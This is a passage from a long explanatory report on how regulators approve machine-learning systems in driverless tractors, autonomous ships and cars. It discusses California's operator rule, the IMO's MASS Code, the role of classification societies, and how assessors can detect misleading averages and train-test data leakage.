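Accident statistics cannot yet show how safe driverless tractors are. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, a California advisory committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving them, there or abroad, largely because accident reporting systems do not distinguish them from conventional tractors. A low number of recorded accidents would therefore be weak evidence that they are safe. In the EU, a contractor analysing machinery accidents for the Commission has struggled with inconsistent national data and limited detail.

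Mining has at least some public incident reports. In 2014 a driverless haul truck and a manned water truck collided at a mine in Western Australia, and the state regulator published an account. One collision is not enough to estimate an accident rate, but it shows that site controls can fail even where they are supposed to cover every vehicle.

### California's rule on tractor operators

The United States has no type approval for tractors, so workplace rules can determine where a driverless one may run. California's rule dates from 1977, according to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. It requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor’s petition for updated autonomous tractor regulations denied*. Regulators wanted to prevent rollovers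 and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors.

Manufacturers have tried twice to change the rule. An industry association petitioned in 2018, and the *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* noted that very little data existed to establish a safety record. Monarch Tractor, which was testing driver-optional tractors under a temporary exemption, petitioned in December 2021 and argued that the rule was ambiguous. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision* quotes the view of Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, that the wording is clear and covers self-driving tractors. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three in June 2022.

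A 2024 Cal/OSHA memo relaxed the position slightly by allowing driverless tractors where no workers are in the danger zone. In effect, California lets operators protect workers by keeping the field empty but not by relying on a system that detects people, whereas the EU rules allow either.

The agency's staff later set out four options for California: allow only small, slow machines in fields where people are present, require a safety driver or observer during testing, approve each machine before commercial use, or leave the rule unchanged. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future* reports that the staff recommended prior approval where workers are present. The board's chair said that no decision was imminent. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) reports that the state code still required human direction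 at the end of August 2026.

Growers have a good argument that driverless machines protect the driver, who can no longer die in a rollover or breathe in pesticide. The remaining risk falls on workers on foot, and the evidence about that risk is poor. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that board members criticised Monarch's trial for producing too little data, although the agency had set the data requirements. A rule that keeps driverless tractors away from workers also prevents anyone from learning how well the tractors detect them. Trials with dummies hidden in real crops, and recordings of every near-miss, would provide some of that evidence without putting anyone in front of a tractor.

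Requiring prior approval would give California a system close to type approval for these machines. Farm groups object that Cal/OSHA already has a regulatory backlog and could receive hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers, many of which update their systems every few years.

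## Ships and marine equipment

Shipyards build ships one at a time or in small series, so authorities approve each ship individually. Radars, compasses and lifejackets are mass-produced and get type approval, much as headlamps do. A neural network that detects other vessels may need both type approval as a product and approval for its use on a particular ship.

### Who approves what at sea

The flag state, the country that registers a ship, is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. The main rules are in SOLAS, an international treaty. Most flag states delegate much of the inspection to classification societies, such as DNV in Norway and Bureau Veritas in France. These societies also have their own rules for hulls and machinery, and owners find it very hard to get insurance without a society's certificate. The same society may therefore inspect a ship for both the owner and the flag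 state. Flag and coastal states "hold ultimate approval responsibility" for autonomous ships, according to IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*.

In the EU, the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU) covers equipment that international conventions require flag states to approve. A notified body examines the type against international test standards, and the manufacturer puts a wheel-shaped mark on each unit. All EU flag states then have to accept the product. DNV and Bureau Veritas are notified bodies as well as classification societies.

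A camera lookout falls outside this system because SOLAS does not require ships to carry one and the directive has no test standard for it. Its manufacturer can ask a classification society for type approval under the society's own rules, but that approval does not oblige any flag state to let a ship rely on the camera.

For the ship itself, SOLAS lets an owner replace a prescribed arrangement if the flag state accepts the alternative as at least as effective. For example, the owner might propose cameras and a control room ashore in place of an officer on the bridge. Equivalence is difficult to show because nobody has measured exactly how safe the conventional arrangement is. Rail applicants have the same difficulty when they compare a system with a train driver.

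### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted common rules for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships, and a flag state uses it where the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. It can also cover a ship with a full crew if, for instance, software navigates the ship on the open sea.

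The code is goal-based. The goal of its navigation chapter is safe navigation. One of the chapter's functional requirements is a means of taking action under the collision regulations, and one expected performance is that decisions to change course or speed are "timely". Where a braking regulation would give a number, the applicant and the flag state instead agree on the criteria, which should ensure the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship".

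The applicant first describes how it will use the ship and assesses the risks. The flag state then approves the preliminary design and a test plan. After the tests, it decides on final approval. Simulations may support full-scale tests but should not replace them. During testing, the ship can operate under a provisional certificate valid only for a stated period and area.

A certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. Unlike with cars, a lenient authority therefore cannot bind other states, although its ships still sail the same seas as theirs.

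The code is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the safety committee's December 2026 session is due to set up a working group to plan an "experience-building phase". A mandatory code is due to be developed in 2028, adopted by July 2030 and brought into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit it. IMO may adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, which would defeat much of the purpose of that phase.

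### Operating limits, remote control and software

IMO took years to agree on basic terms. It began work on the subject in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), but the committee did not settle on "operational envelope" until June 2023, according to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies.

The operational envelope covers the whole ship, while each system has its own operational design domain. If fog prevents a lookout camera from seeing, the camera system has left its domain, but as long as the radar and an officer can take over, the ship is still inside its envelope and may continue in a "degraded state". If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a predefined fallback state. Such a state is harder to design than a car's emergency stop, because a ship that stops its engine in a busy strait drifts. Depending on the risk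 assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states. The code also suggests traffic limits, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and may be ashore only if nobody is on board. Control must never be possible from two places at once, and the data connection must keep working after any single failure. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If it is approved for operators who control one ship and then adds a second, the flag state may need to review the approval.

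The code requires that crew or remote operators always be "able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions. It is stricter here than UN Regulation 185, which allows cars to have features with no fallback user.

The software chapter requires software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, which would exclude most learned components if read literally. The next sentence of the code is milder and calls for relevant staff to understand the technology and for data sources to be auditable. An assessor can use that sentence to demand the training records. But the chapter does not mention machine learning, and the standards it lists are for conventional software and computer systems.

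The code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, such as updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. A retrained lookout network could miss more kayaks even if all three are unchanged, so the flag state should also treat updates that may affect detection performance as major modifications.

### How classification societies assess learned components

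DNV (2025) has offered AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships since January 2025. A notation is a label on the ship's class certificate that shows which function the system performs, how independently it does so, and where the people in control are. In an example from DNV, AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) means that the navigation system gives advice on some parts of the voyage and steers under supervision on others, with control possible from the ship or elsewhere. The label is useful to a flag state, but it doesn't show how often the system fails to detect a small boat.

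An assessor can use DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice (DNV-RP-0671) that is not specific to ships. As Hafver (2025) describes it in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, the applicant makes claims about the system and supports them with evidence, as in a safety case. Each company involved produces its own module of the argument, and "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For example, the network's developer may rely on the camera maker's claim that images stay sharp up to a certain level of vibration, and the shipyard then has to mount the camera where vibration does not exceed that level. If the images blur, the contracts show who has to fix the problem. Car makers and their software suppliers could use a similar arrangement.

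The practice sets requirements for the assurance process but no general pass mark for a network, so the assessor still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

DNV has argued that a conventional certificate, normally valid for three to five years, could be invalidated "with each collected data point". This is an exaggeration for a network with frozen weights, though new data may show that the original evidence was too optimistic. DNV later said, more usefully, that companies should keep monitoring the system and updating the evidence as models and operating conditions change.

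Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a guidance note from its marine and offshore division devoted to machine learning. A conference summary, Electric & Hybrid Marine World Expo's *Recommendations for assessing machine learning systems in autonomous shipping* (2025), lists data governance, robustness, human oversight, and control of the model throughout its life among the note's topics. It also describes the note as aligned with the EU's AI Act, although the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to marine equipment. DNV's framework starts from claims about the complete system, while the Bureau Veritas note follows the development of the model. An applicant could sensibly use DNV's framework to build the argument and the Bureau Veritas topics to check it for gaps.

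### Approving a camera lookout

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a camera system that helps the officer on watch spot small boats. Kayaks and fibreglass boats return weak radar echoes and often carry no transponder. The system only advises, and the officer still keeps a lookout.

The manufacturer first has to turn this function into a distance. A coastal cargo ship at 12 knots and a boat coming towards it at 8 knots close at 20 knots, or 10.3 metres a second. If the officer needs two minutes to find the boat and decide what to do, and the ship needs another two to turn clear, the system has to report the boat at

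20 × 4/60 = 1.33 nautical miles

or about 2.5 kilometres. With a focal length of 10,000 pixels, ten times that of the town shuttle's camera, a boat two metres high appears eight pixels high at that distance. An image 4,000 pixels wide then covers about 23 degrees, so it takes ten cameras to watch the 225 degrees ahead and to the sides.

At night, a boat's lights limit how far away the camera can detect it. Under the collision regulations, the white all-round light of a boat under 12 metres must be visible for two nautical miles, but its red and green sidelights for only one. At 1.33 miles, the camera may therefore detect the boat but not its heading. A rowing boat needs only a torch, which the rower must show in time to prevent a collision.

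Reference data establish what was really on the water. *Studie zur Bewertung von Algorithmen für nautische Anwendungen* (Stach, 2024), a study for the German maritime agency BSH, lists common measures for scoring a network against labelled images, including how well its boxes overlap with the correct ones. But people can label only the boats they can see in the image, so the network gets no penalty for missing a kayak that was too faint for the labeller to see. The manufacturer should therefore also hire boats, fit them with satellite receivers and compare the network's reports with the boats' recorded positions.

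The amount of data matters too. For DNV's *AI on Watch*, a student competition, the organisers supplied 464 annotated camera images from a Hurtigruten ship. That is enough for an exercise, but it would be limited evidence for an approval. Even if every image showed a different small boat and the network found them all, it could still be missing one boat in 155. The images probably show fewer than 464 different boats.

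Sea trials expose the system to conditions that stored images lack, such as salt on the lens, a pitching deck, and swell that hides a kayak for seconds at a time. Testers can also use the trials to estimate how many boats both the system and a human observer missed. An officer keeps a log without seeing the system's display. Suppose the officer records 180 small boats, the system reports 190, and 171 are on both lists. The system found 171 of the officer's 180 boats, or 95%. If the two miss boats independently, the system also found 95% of all the boats, so there were 190/0.95 = 200. The two lists together contain 199 boats, so by this estimate the officer and the system both missed one.

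The weakest assumption is that the officer and the camera miss boats independently, as it was with the shuttle's camera and lidar. Low sun can hide the same grey kayak from both, and then the true number of missed boats is higher than estimated. The hired boats provide a check because their positions are known whether or not anyone sees them.

The certificate should then be limited to what the trials covered. For this system it might read:

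| Limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| Advice only, with an officer keeping lookout | The officer may see boats that the cameras miss |
| Ship's speed up to 12 knots | A faster ship needs earlier warning |
| Visibility of at least 3 nautical miles | The trials included no thicker haze |
| Waves up to 2 metres | Higher waves hide small boats for longer |
| At night, lit vessels only | The cameras cannot reliably detect unlit boats |
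| Named cameras, mounting heights and software version | Other images may differ from those in the trials |

A type approval with these limits could cover hundreds of units, but a surveyor still has to check each ship because a crane, for example, may block one camera's view. If an owner later wants to sail at night without a human lookout, the approval is of little help because it was based on a lookout being present.

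### Why "good seamanship" is hard to test

If the software also steers, it must avoid the boat as well as detect it. The collision regulations require action "in ample time" and "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship". Trained officers understand these phrases, and courts can apply them after an accident, but a tester needs a criterion that can be applied before any accident happens.

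An obvious candidate is the distance at which the ships pass. Suppose two ships at 12 knots approach each other at right angles and will collide unless one gives way. If the give-way ship turns to starboard by an angle *θ* when both are a distance *d* from the crossing point, the closest they come is

*d*(1 + sin *θ* − cos *θ*) / √(2 + 2 sin *θ*)

A 10-degree turn made 4.5 nautical miles before the crossing point gives a passing distance of 0.55 miles, as does a 30-degree turn only 1.5 miles before it. Both would pass a test that requires half a mile, but an experienced officer could object to either. The regulations require a change of course large enough for the other ship to notice readily, and a 10-degree turn may be too small. The 30-degree turn comes seven and a half minutes before the crossing, which is late if the other ship's officer is already wondering what the ship will do.

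The authority could add a minimum turn and a minimum time. These would work for two ships in open water, but in a narrow channel a 30-degree turn may put the ship aground. The regulations allow for this by requiring such action only "if the circumstances of the case admit", and they also call for ships to depart from the ordinary rules to avoid immediate danger. Fixed limits would penalise a system for acting correctly in these cases.

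Fixed limits are therefore best kept for simple encounters. For crowded or confined waters, several experienced masters could grade recordings without knowing whether a person or software was steering. If they disagree widely about human-steered recordings too, the tester cannot use that scenario to tell good seamanship from bad and should not base a pass or fail on it.

### Approvals and trials so far

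Much of the practical work has concerned systems that advise a crew. One such system, HiNAS, helps navigators avoid collisions while keeping to a good route and speed. It is made by Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. In September 2023 DNV issued a design verification report for HiNAS, an intermediate step that does not replace testing. A year later DNV and Avikus began the test phase towards type approval, according to DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024).

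Ship Technology reported that DNV and its partners planned to try object detection and collision avoidance on the working Norwegian ferry Bastø VI, with an operator in the loop. DNV's *SIMAROS* describes an assurance framework for navigation advice in another ferry project, and gives DNV's opinion that the existing way of assuring ship safety cannot handle such complex systems. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland entered service in 2022 with people on board, though its owner intends to run it without a crew.

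It is sensible to require that a ship keep its crew during a trial, but as with supervised driving, trial reports should then record how many times the crew intervened and what would probably have happened if it had not.

### Who pays the society

Shipowners and equipment makers choose the classification society and pay its fees, so a society that is stricter than its competitors may lose customers. Societies also have wide discretion when they assess learned components, because there are few fixed limits.

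The roles can overlap further. Hafver's slides list "classification and advisory" as one of DNV's lines of business. In the Bastø VI project, DNV worked with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and the ferry's operator. Such projects are probably the best way for a classification society to learn how these systems fail, but staff who helped develop a system should not later decide whether it is good enough.

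Classification societies reply that their certificates have value only if insurers and flag states trust them, and that no single customer is large enough to dictate terms. DNV belongs to a foundation, which reduces the pressure for profit, though DNV still needs customers. Under EU law, recognised societies must not be controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders, or depend substantially on one company for revenue. Flag states can withdraw the authority they delegate to a society, and courts can punish failures. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the Italian society RINA, which had certified the ship.

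These checks matter, but they work best for familiar hazards. A second surveyor can measure corrosion in a hull. If a classification society accepts too little test data for a neural network that keeps lookout, people may not notice the mistake until a ship hits a boat, and they may miss it even then.

IMO also directly audits classification societies' rules for the construction of bulk carriers and oil tankers. DNV reports that the latest round found the rules of all twelve IACS members and two other societies satisfactory. Extending these audits to the assessment of autonomous ships would be worthwhile, particularly if the auditors examined a sample of the societies' decisions as well as their written rules. A flag state could also choose and pay for a second assessor when a society first approves a new kind of learned system.

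## Whether assessors can judge machine learning

An assessor who checks brakes needs good instruments and a formula. For a learned component, the manufacturer submits test scores, a data coverage table and an argument, and the assessor has to recognise when a figure that looks good is wrong. That takes some knowledge of how developers train and test neural networks, which the law barely requires.

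### What the law asks of assessors

Paragraph 17 of the draft of UN Regulation 185 covers the competence of approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs records the United Kingdom's explanation that the paragraph binds only "granting Approval Authorities" and not those that accept approvals from abroad.

The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. The original text on EUR-Lex requires anyone who assesses the safety concept or audits the safety management system to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of today's SOTIF standard. They must also understand the link to cybersecurity, and prove all this with qualifications or training records. The clause doesn't mention machine learning, and it predates ISO/PAS 8800 by two years. Yet the same regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their perception systems are robust against faulty sensor data and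 bad weather, so assessors must judge evidence that will usually concern a neural network.

Before an authority designates a technical service, it has to check that the service is competent. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires the auditors who do this to be independent, to be trained in assessment, and to have specific knowledge of the technical area in which the service will work. If the authority defines that area broadly, as automated vehicles for example, it could accept an auditor who has worked on steering electronics for 20 years but has never examined a training dataset. A technical service must state any limits of its capability when it applies, but it will lose business if it admits to having no machine-learning staff.

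EU product laws set similar conditions for the notified bodies that assess machinery, rail subsystems and marine equipment. These bodies must have staff with technical knowledge and appropriate experience, and may not tie assessors' pay to the result. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that the guidance on Regulation 185 refer to ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for the competence and impartiality of test laboratories. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed text does not require accreditation to the standard. An accredited laboratory will measure the gap between a shuttle and a dummy accurately, but accreditation does not show that its staff can tell whether the dummies were a good choice.

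Regulation 171, on driver assistance, also leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the authority has to establish that the manufacturer's explanation of its safety concept is "understandable, logical" and that the validation plan is suitable and complete. It also simulates a fault in at least one unit and tests selected functions, using the manufacturer's procedures unless the regulation specifies one. Simulating a fault does not show whether a working network misses pedestrians, and the manufacturer's explanation can be logical even if it relies on a badly constructed test.

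Volkswagen deceived European authorities by programming diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only while it was running. Afterwards, the European Commission (2016) proposed the present framework law to overcome the type-approval system's "flaws and gaps" and restore public trust. An expert with access to Volkswagen's code could read the rules it followed, but a network that has adapted too closely to a known set of test scenarios contains no such rule.

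### One review for many countries

Under mutual recognition, one authority's weakness affects every country that applies the regulation. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw and any one authority has a 50% chance of noticing it. If ten authorities reviewed the case independently, the chance that at least one of them noticed would be

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

A single review has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, and possibly less, because a manufacturer can apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding. The advantage of ten reviews is smaller in practice, because authorities tend to overlook the same things. If none of the ten asks how the developers divided their data, all ten will miss a mistake in that division.

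Some countries depend entirely on foreign assessors. Australia's representative reminded GRVA in January 2026 that the country belongs to the 1958 treaty but issues no type approvals. Other countries could still decide whether to recognise the Dutch authority's approval of Tesla's assistance system, which was granted through an exemption. ARY News reports that Tesla asked Estonia and Finland to recognise it, and that both wanted to review the Dutch material first. A country that applies Regulation 185 will not be able to choose whether to recognise approvals issued under it.

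Under one proposal, an authority granting an approval that covers several territories would have to notify the receiving authorities at least 30 days in advance. The proposal also includes a review period and a procedure for disputes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA do not support compulsory notice, though they would support sharing documents on safe operation during the approval process. Thirty days is short for reviewing a safety case that took months to assess, but it gives the receiving authorities time to ask some good questions.

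Certificates for management systems require additional trust, because the authority that approves a vehicle may rely on an audit by a foreign counterpart. A proposal in UNECE documents would amend the 1958 treaty to make clear that the approving authority is still responsible for every aspect of its approval. The authority would then have a good reason to find out what the foreign auditor checked.

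### A good average and a bad night

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its detector found 98.8% of 10,000 pedestrians. Divided by time of day, the (invented) results look like this:

| Pedestrians | Number in the test | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 9,500 | 9,452 | 99.5% |
| At night | 500 | 425 | 85% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,877 | 98.8% |

The network misses about one in seven pedestrians at night. Night-time pedestrians make up 5% of the pedestrians in the test but 61% of those missed. An assessor who checks only that the overall detection rate exceeds a limit of, say, 98% would pass the network.

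The average also depends on which pedestrians are in the test. If half the people a town shuttle meets in winter are out after dark, the same network would detect 92% of all the people the shuttle meets and miss one in 13. The developers could raise the reported average to 99.4% by adding 90,000 more daytime pedestrians, without changing the network. This could happen unintentionally, because daytime images are easier to collect. The ITF gives a similar example, in which a company tests mostly in a neighbourhood where operating is cheap, so its data do not represent the places where its vehicles will run.

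Separate day and night results may not be enough. Of the 500 people at night, 450 might have been under street lamps, where the network detected 405 (90%), and 50 on unlit stretches, where it detected 20 (40%). The assessor should keep dividing the results until the groups match the conditions in the operational design domain.

Results for small groups are uncertain. If the network had detected all 50 people on the unlit stretches, its true miss rate there could still be almost 6%. And if the assessor compares 40 groups with the average, about two will look unusually bad or good by chance at the usual 5% level. A group with a suspicious result can be checked by testing it again with new people. Without that second test, a developer who dismisses a bad result as chance has not shown that it was.

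### The same pedestrian in training and testing

An assessor trained in SOTIF would probably ask about darkness, because that standard covers conditions that trigger failures. Data leakage is easier to overlook. It occurs when information from the test gets into the training data and makes the test too easy.

Suppose developers film 200 pedestrians for ten seconds each at 30 images a second, which produces 60,000 images. A program sets aside a random fifth of them, or 12,000, for testing. No image is in both sets, so the developers can truthfully state that they kept training and test data separate.

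But a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves less than 5 centimetres between one image and the next. For a typical test image, the chance that the image just before or just after it went into training is

1 − 0.2² = 96%

All 200 people are almost certain to appear in both sets. The test therefore measures how well the network detects people it has already seen, in the same coats and on the same street. If it detects them 99.5% of the time but strangers only 90%, the developers will report one miss in 200 when the vehicle would miss one person in ten.

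The correct method keeps all the images of a person in the same set, for example by using 160 people for training and 40 for testing. Separating streets and recording days is better still, because the network may have learned the background. Counting people also shows that the test is much smaller than its 12,000 images made it seem. Even if the network detected all 40 new people, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

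Leakage can happen in less obvious ways. Developers often enlarge a dataset with mirrored or brightened copies of their images, and a copy may end up in the test set while the original is in the training set. A supplier may sell overlapping recordings to the team that trains the network and the team that tests it. The network may also have first been trained on a public collection that supplied the test images.

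An assessor can look for leakage without special tools by picking 20 test images at random and asking for the most similar images in the training data. If a tenth of the test images have a near-duplicate there, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. An authority with its own secret images can also compare the system's score on those with its score on the original test images. A much lower score on the secret images suggests leakage, although a different camera could also cause the drop.

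### Questions that expose the problem

| Question for the manufacturer | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What is the result for each condition in the operating domain? | The number of different people tested and missed in each | Only an overall percentage |
| How often will the vehicle meet each condition? | An estimate from the actual route and timetable | The proportions in the test data |
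| When did you choose the groups? | Before seeing the results | Afterwards |
| What did you keep together when you divided the data? | People, streets and recording days | "We divided the images at random" |
| Which training images most resemble these 20 test images? | Images of other people in other places | The same person a moment later |
| How many versions of the network have you tried on this test? | A known number, then a final test on fresh data | Nobody kept count |

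Anyone could learn to ask these questions in an afternoon, but judging the answers takes more experience. For example, a developer might give the plausible answer that the team divided the data by recording and not by image. The assessor has to know enough to ask how long a recording is. If the camera saves a new recording every ten seconds, a pedestrian waiting at a crossing could appear at the end of one and the start of the next, and so end up in both the training and test data.

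### How many assessors could do this?

The evidence on capacity is limited. The ITF concluded in 2025 that public authorities and their staff must keep building knowledge and skills, and that this is difficult because the skills are concentrated in the private sector. This is very plausible, but the conclusion is general and draws on an expert roundtable in January 2023. It does not show how many machine-learning specialists the RDW, the KBA, the VCA or NHTSA employs.

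The ITF report itself shows how easily advice on the subject can go wrong. It describes the AI software in automated vehicles as neither stable nor fixed and says it may substantially rewrite itself after certification, but a network with frozen weights does not do this. An assessor who relied on the report's description might spend days looking for software that changes itself and forget to ask how the company will test its next retrained version.

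The evidence about individual authorities is mostly indirect. The RDW had its own data experts review Tesla's statistics, but it keeps its evaluation confidential, as Reuters reported, so outsiders cannot tell which questions those experts asked. In January 2026 the KBA helped to write a paper on uses of AI in cars, and a few weeks later Germany submitted another on potential challenges for type approval, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs. The VCA co-wrote the British paper on approving driving systems separately from the car. Each of these authorities therefore has people working on automated driving or AI, but the papers do not show whether it has enough of them to examine several applications at once.

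NHTSA's position is different because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its staff need these skills mainly to investigate defects once cars are on the road, when they can examine real failures but people may already have been hurt.

A notified body's designation shows that a national authority accepted its competence for a category of products. The designation is weak evidence of how well the body's staff would handle a test set that had leaked into the training data.

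Some of the necessary skill is ordinary statistics. An assessor can notice that one crash rate counts milder crashes than another, as in the Tesla figures that Reuters examined, without understanding neural networks. An authority with good statisticians and no machine-learning specialists would therefore catch part of the problem, probably including the bad night-time result, but would be less likely to notice leakage.

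A better test than counting specialists would be to send several authorities, technical services and notified bodies a fictitious safety case with ten planted errors, including a misleading average and test data that had leaked into training. The number of specialists doesn't measure how good their reviews are. If one organisation found eight errors and another found two, regulators would know which assessors needed training. The exercise would reveal no manufacturer's secrets, and repeating it every year with new errors would show whether assessors were improving.

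### A disputed invoice for €365,000

In Europe the manufacturer pays for expert review. In April 2025 the RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work on the company's assistance system. Lambert, summarising emails that Reuters obtained, reports that Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account for every RDW employee on the project. Tesla also objected to paying for five RDW employees to visit its factory near Berlin.

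The sum looks modest for the task. At an assumed €150 an hour, it would pay for about 2,400 hours, or three people working full time for the five months. It comes to about €9 for each of the nearly 40,000 Teslas that had used the system on Dutch roads by June 2026.

A week after the complaint, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward". The News International describes this as a proposal to reduce the depth of the review, but the quoted words could also mean fewer trips or shorter meetings. The RDW says it treats all manufacturers objectively and independently. The emails do not prove that the assessment became weaker, and the authority later completed more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

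The other exchanges are harder to dismiss. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and the RDW offered to monitor part of the testing remotely. An inspector watching a video can see whether the car stopped but cannot easily ask for the dummy to start from somewhere else. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee answered that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". The RDW may have covered updates when it separately certified Tesla's update process. But new networks reach the car through updates, so an assessor should want the technical details.

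Tesla was entitled to ask for an itemised bill. But a company paying by the hour saves money when the assessor asks fewer questions, and an authority that wants to keep its customers may go along with this. Authorities could avoid the problem by fixing the scope and price of the review before it starts, and by letting only staff outside the project discuss the bill. They would need to be able to widen the scope if the assessors found something worrying.

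### Help from the UN groups

WP.29's informal group on AI originally had until June 2026 to compile common terms, a list of uses and a reference document. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026) records that WP.29 revised the group's terms of reference in March 2026. The European Commission's representative questioned whether the new version would still meet several countries' needs. Sweden supported the change but pointed out that someone must eventually clarify how approval authorities and technical services should assess AI.

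By June the group had definitions, a list of uses and an unfinished draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). UNECE records show that in July the chairs offered to rework the draft because of structural shortcomings. The reference document is now due in June 2027, and working documents must be submitted 12 weeks before a session, so the experts have until about the end of March to finish.

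The definitions that UNECE published in May cover terms such as neural network, transformer and trustworthiness, and should prevent some misunderstandings between assessors and developers. The draft reference document lists risks at each stage of development, including insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the data. An assessor who knew both terms would be more likely to ask about pedestrians at night, but couldn't tell from a list of risks whether the answer was satisfactory.

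The draft of May 2026 still covered networks that assess the driver or monitor the occupants, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but in June the experts limited it to driving functions, as UNECE reports. This cut seems a mistake, because the safety of supervised systems depends on the driver's attention, and the cameras that check it often rely on neural networks too. An assessor has to ask the same questions about these cameras, such as whether they work equally well when the driver wears sunglasses.

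The workshop on implementing Regulation 185, which began in October 2026, could be more immediately useful. It is meant to let authorities and industry exchange practical experience and interpretations under both vehicle treaties, and participants can send in questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The TÜV Association, which represents German inspection organisations, and OICA share the secretariat, so assessors and manufacturers will both help to run it. This should keep the discussion practical, but the authorities need part of the workshop to themselves, because manufacturers should not learn in advance exactly what the assessors will check.

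The workshop can recommend changes to the regulation, but the group that amends Regulation 185 has set October 2027 as an intermediate milestone for proposals and October 2028 as the final one, according to UNECE. A requirement that assessors understand machine learning could therefore be years away. Worked examples could come sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) has a table that puts the regulatory text next to explanations and examples, and a leaky test set would be a good example to include.

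### Hired specialists and shared test centres

An authority that cannot recruit specialists can hire them for a single application. Twenty days of their work at an assumed €1,500 a day would cost €30,000, or 8% of the disputed Dutch invoice. That is a small addition for a review that could find a twentyfold error in the miss rate, like the one in the leakage example.

Independence is a bigger obstacle than cost. Since most of the expertise is in industry, a specialist may have worked for the applicant or a competitor, or may hope to. University researchers are often less dependent on one company, though car makers fund some of their work. The authority should ask specialists to disclose their recent clients and funding, and publish the answers where it can. It also needs at least one employee who can understand the specialist's report and recognise when it doesn't answer the question. Without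 such an employee, the authority has to trust the consultant instead of the manufacturer, and it loses the expertise when the contract ends.

Several authorities could instead share a test centre that keeps a secret set of test images, maintains simulators and employs permanent specialists. If a good collection of labelled images cost €5 million, 20 authorities would pay €250,000 each. The centre's staff would see applications from many manufacturers and learn which mistakes are common. Manufacturers would also gain less from choosing a lenient authority, because every application would face the same tests.

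If the shared secret images leaked, or showed too few people at night, every authority would have the same problem at once. The images would also have to suit each applicant's cameras. The centre could reduce these problems by recording new scenes with the applicant's own cameras and replacing part of the collection every year. The approval authority should still make the decision and treat the centre's score as one piece of evidence.

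### Would auditing processes require less expertise?

Some regulators would prefer to audit how companies develop AI instead of assessing each network, and the Dutch proposal for an AI management system is the most developed version of this idea. One attraction is that auditors already know how to check whether a company has procedures, follows them and keeps records. They don't need to understand neural networks to check a company's safety policy under Regulation 185, for instance, because they look for "evidence of commitment to safety", according to UNECE documents.

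But the leakage example shows that an auditor with no knowledge of machine learning can confirm that a company follows its method without being able to judge whether the method works. The company's procedure might require developers to keep training and test data separate. The auditor would find the rule, a signed record for each version and a program that checks for duplicate files, all genuine. Only someone who knows that neighbouring images are nearly identical would see that the rule is inadequate.

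Process audits do make better use of a scarce specialist's time. If a company produces 12 versions of a network a year and checking one properly takes five days, checking all of them takes 60 days. A ten-day audit of the process, plus a full check of two versions chosen at random, takes 20 days.

If only one version is bad, the sample would include it only one time in six. A mistake in the method is much easier to catch, because a company that divides its images at random will probably do so for every version, and the specialist will see the mistake in the first one they open. Authorities short of specialists should therefore send the ones they have to the process audit, with the right to open the data behind any version.
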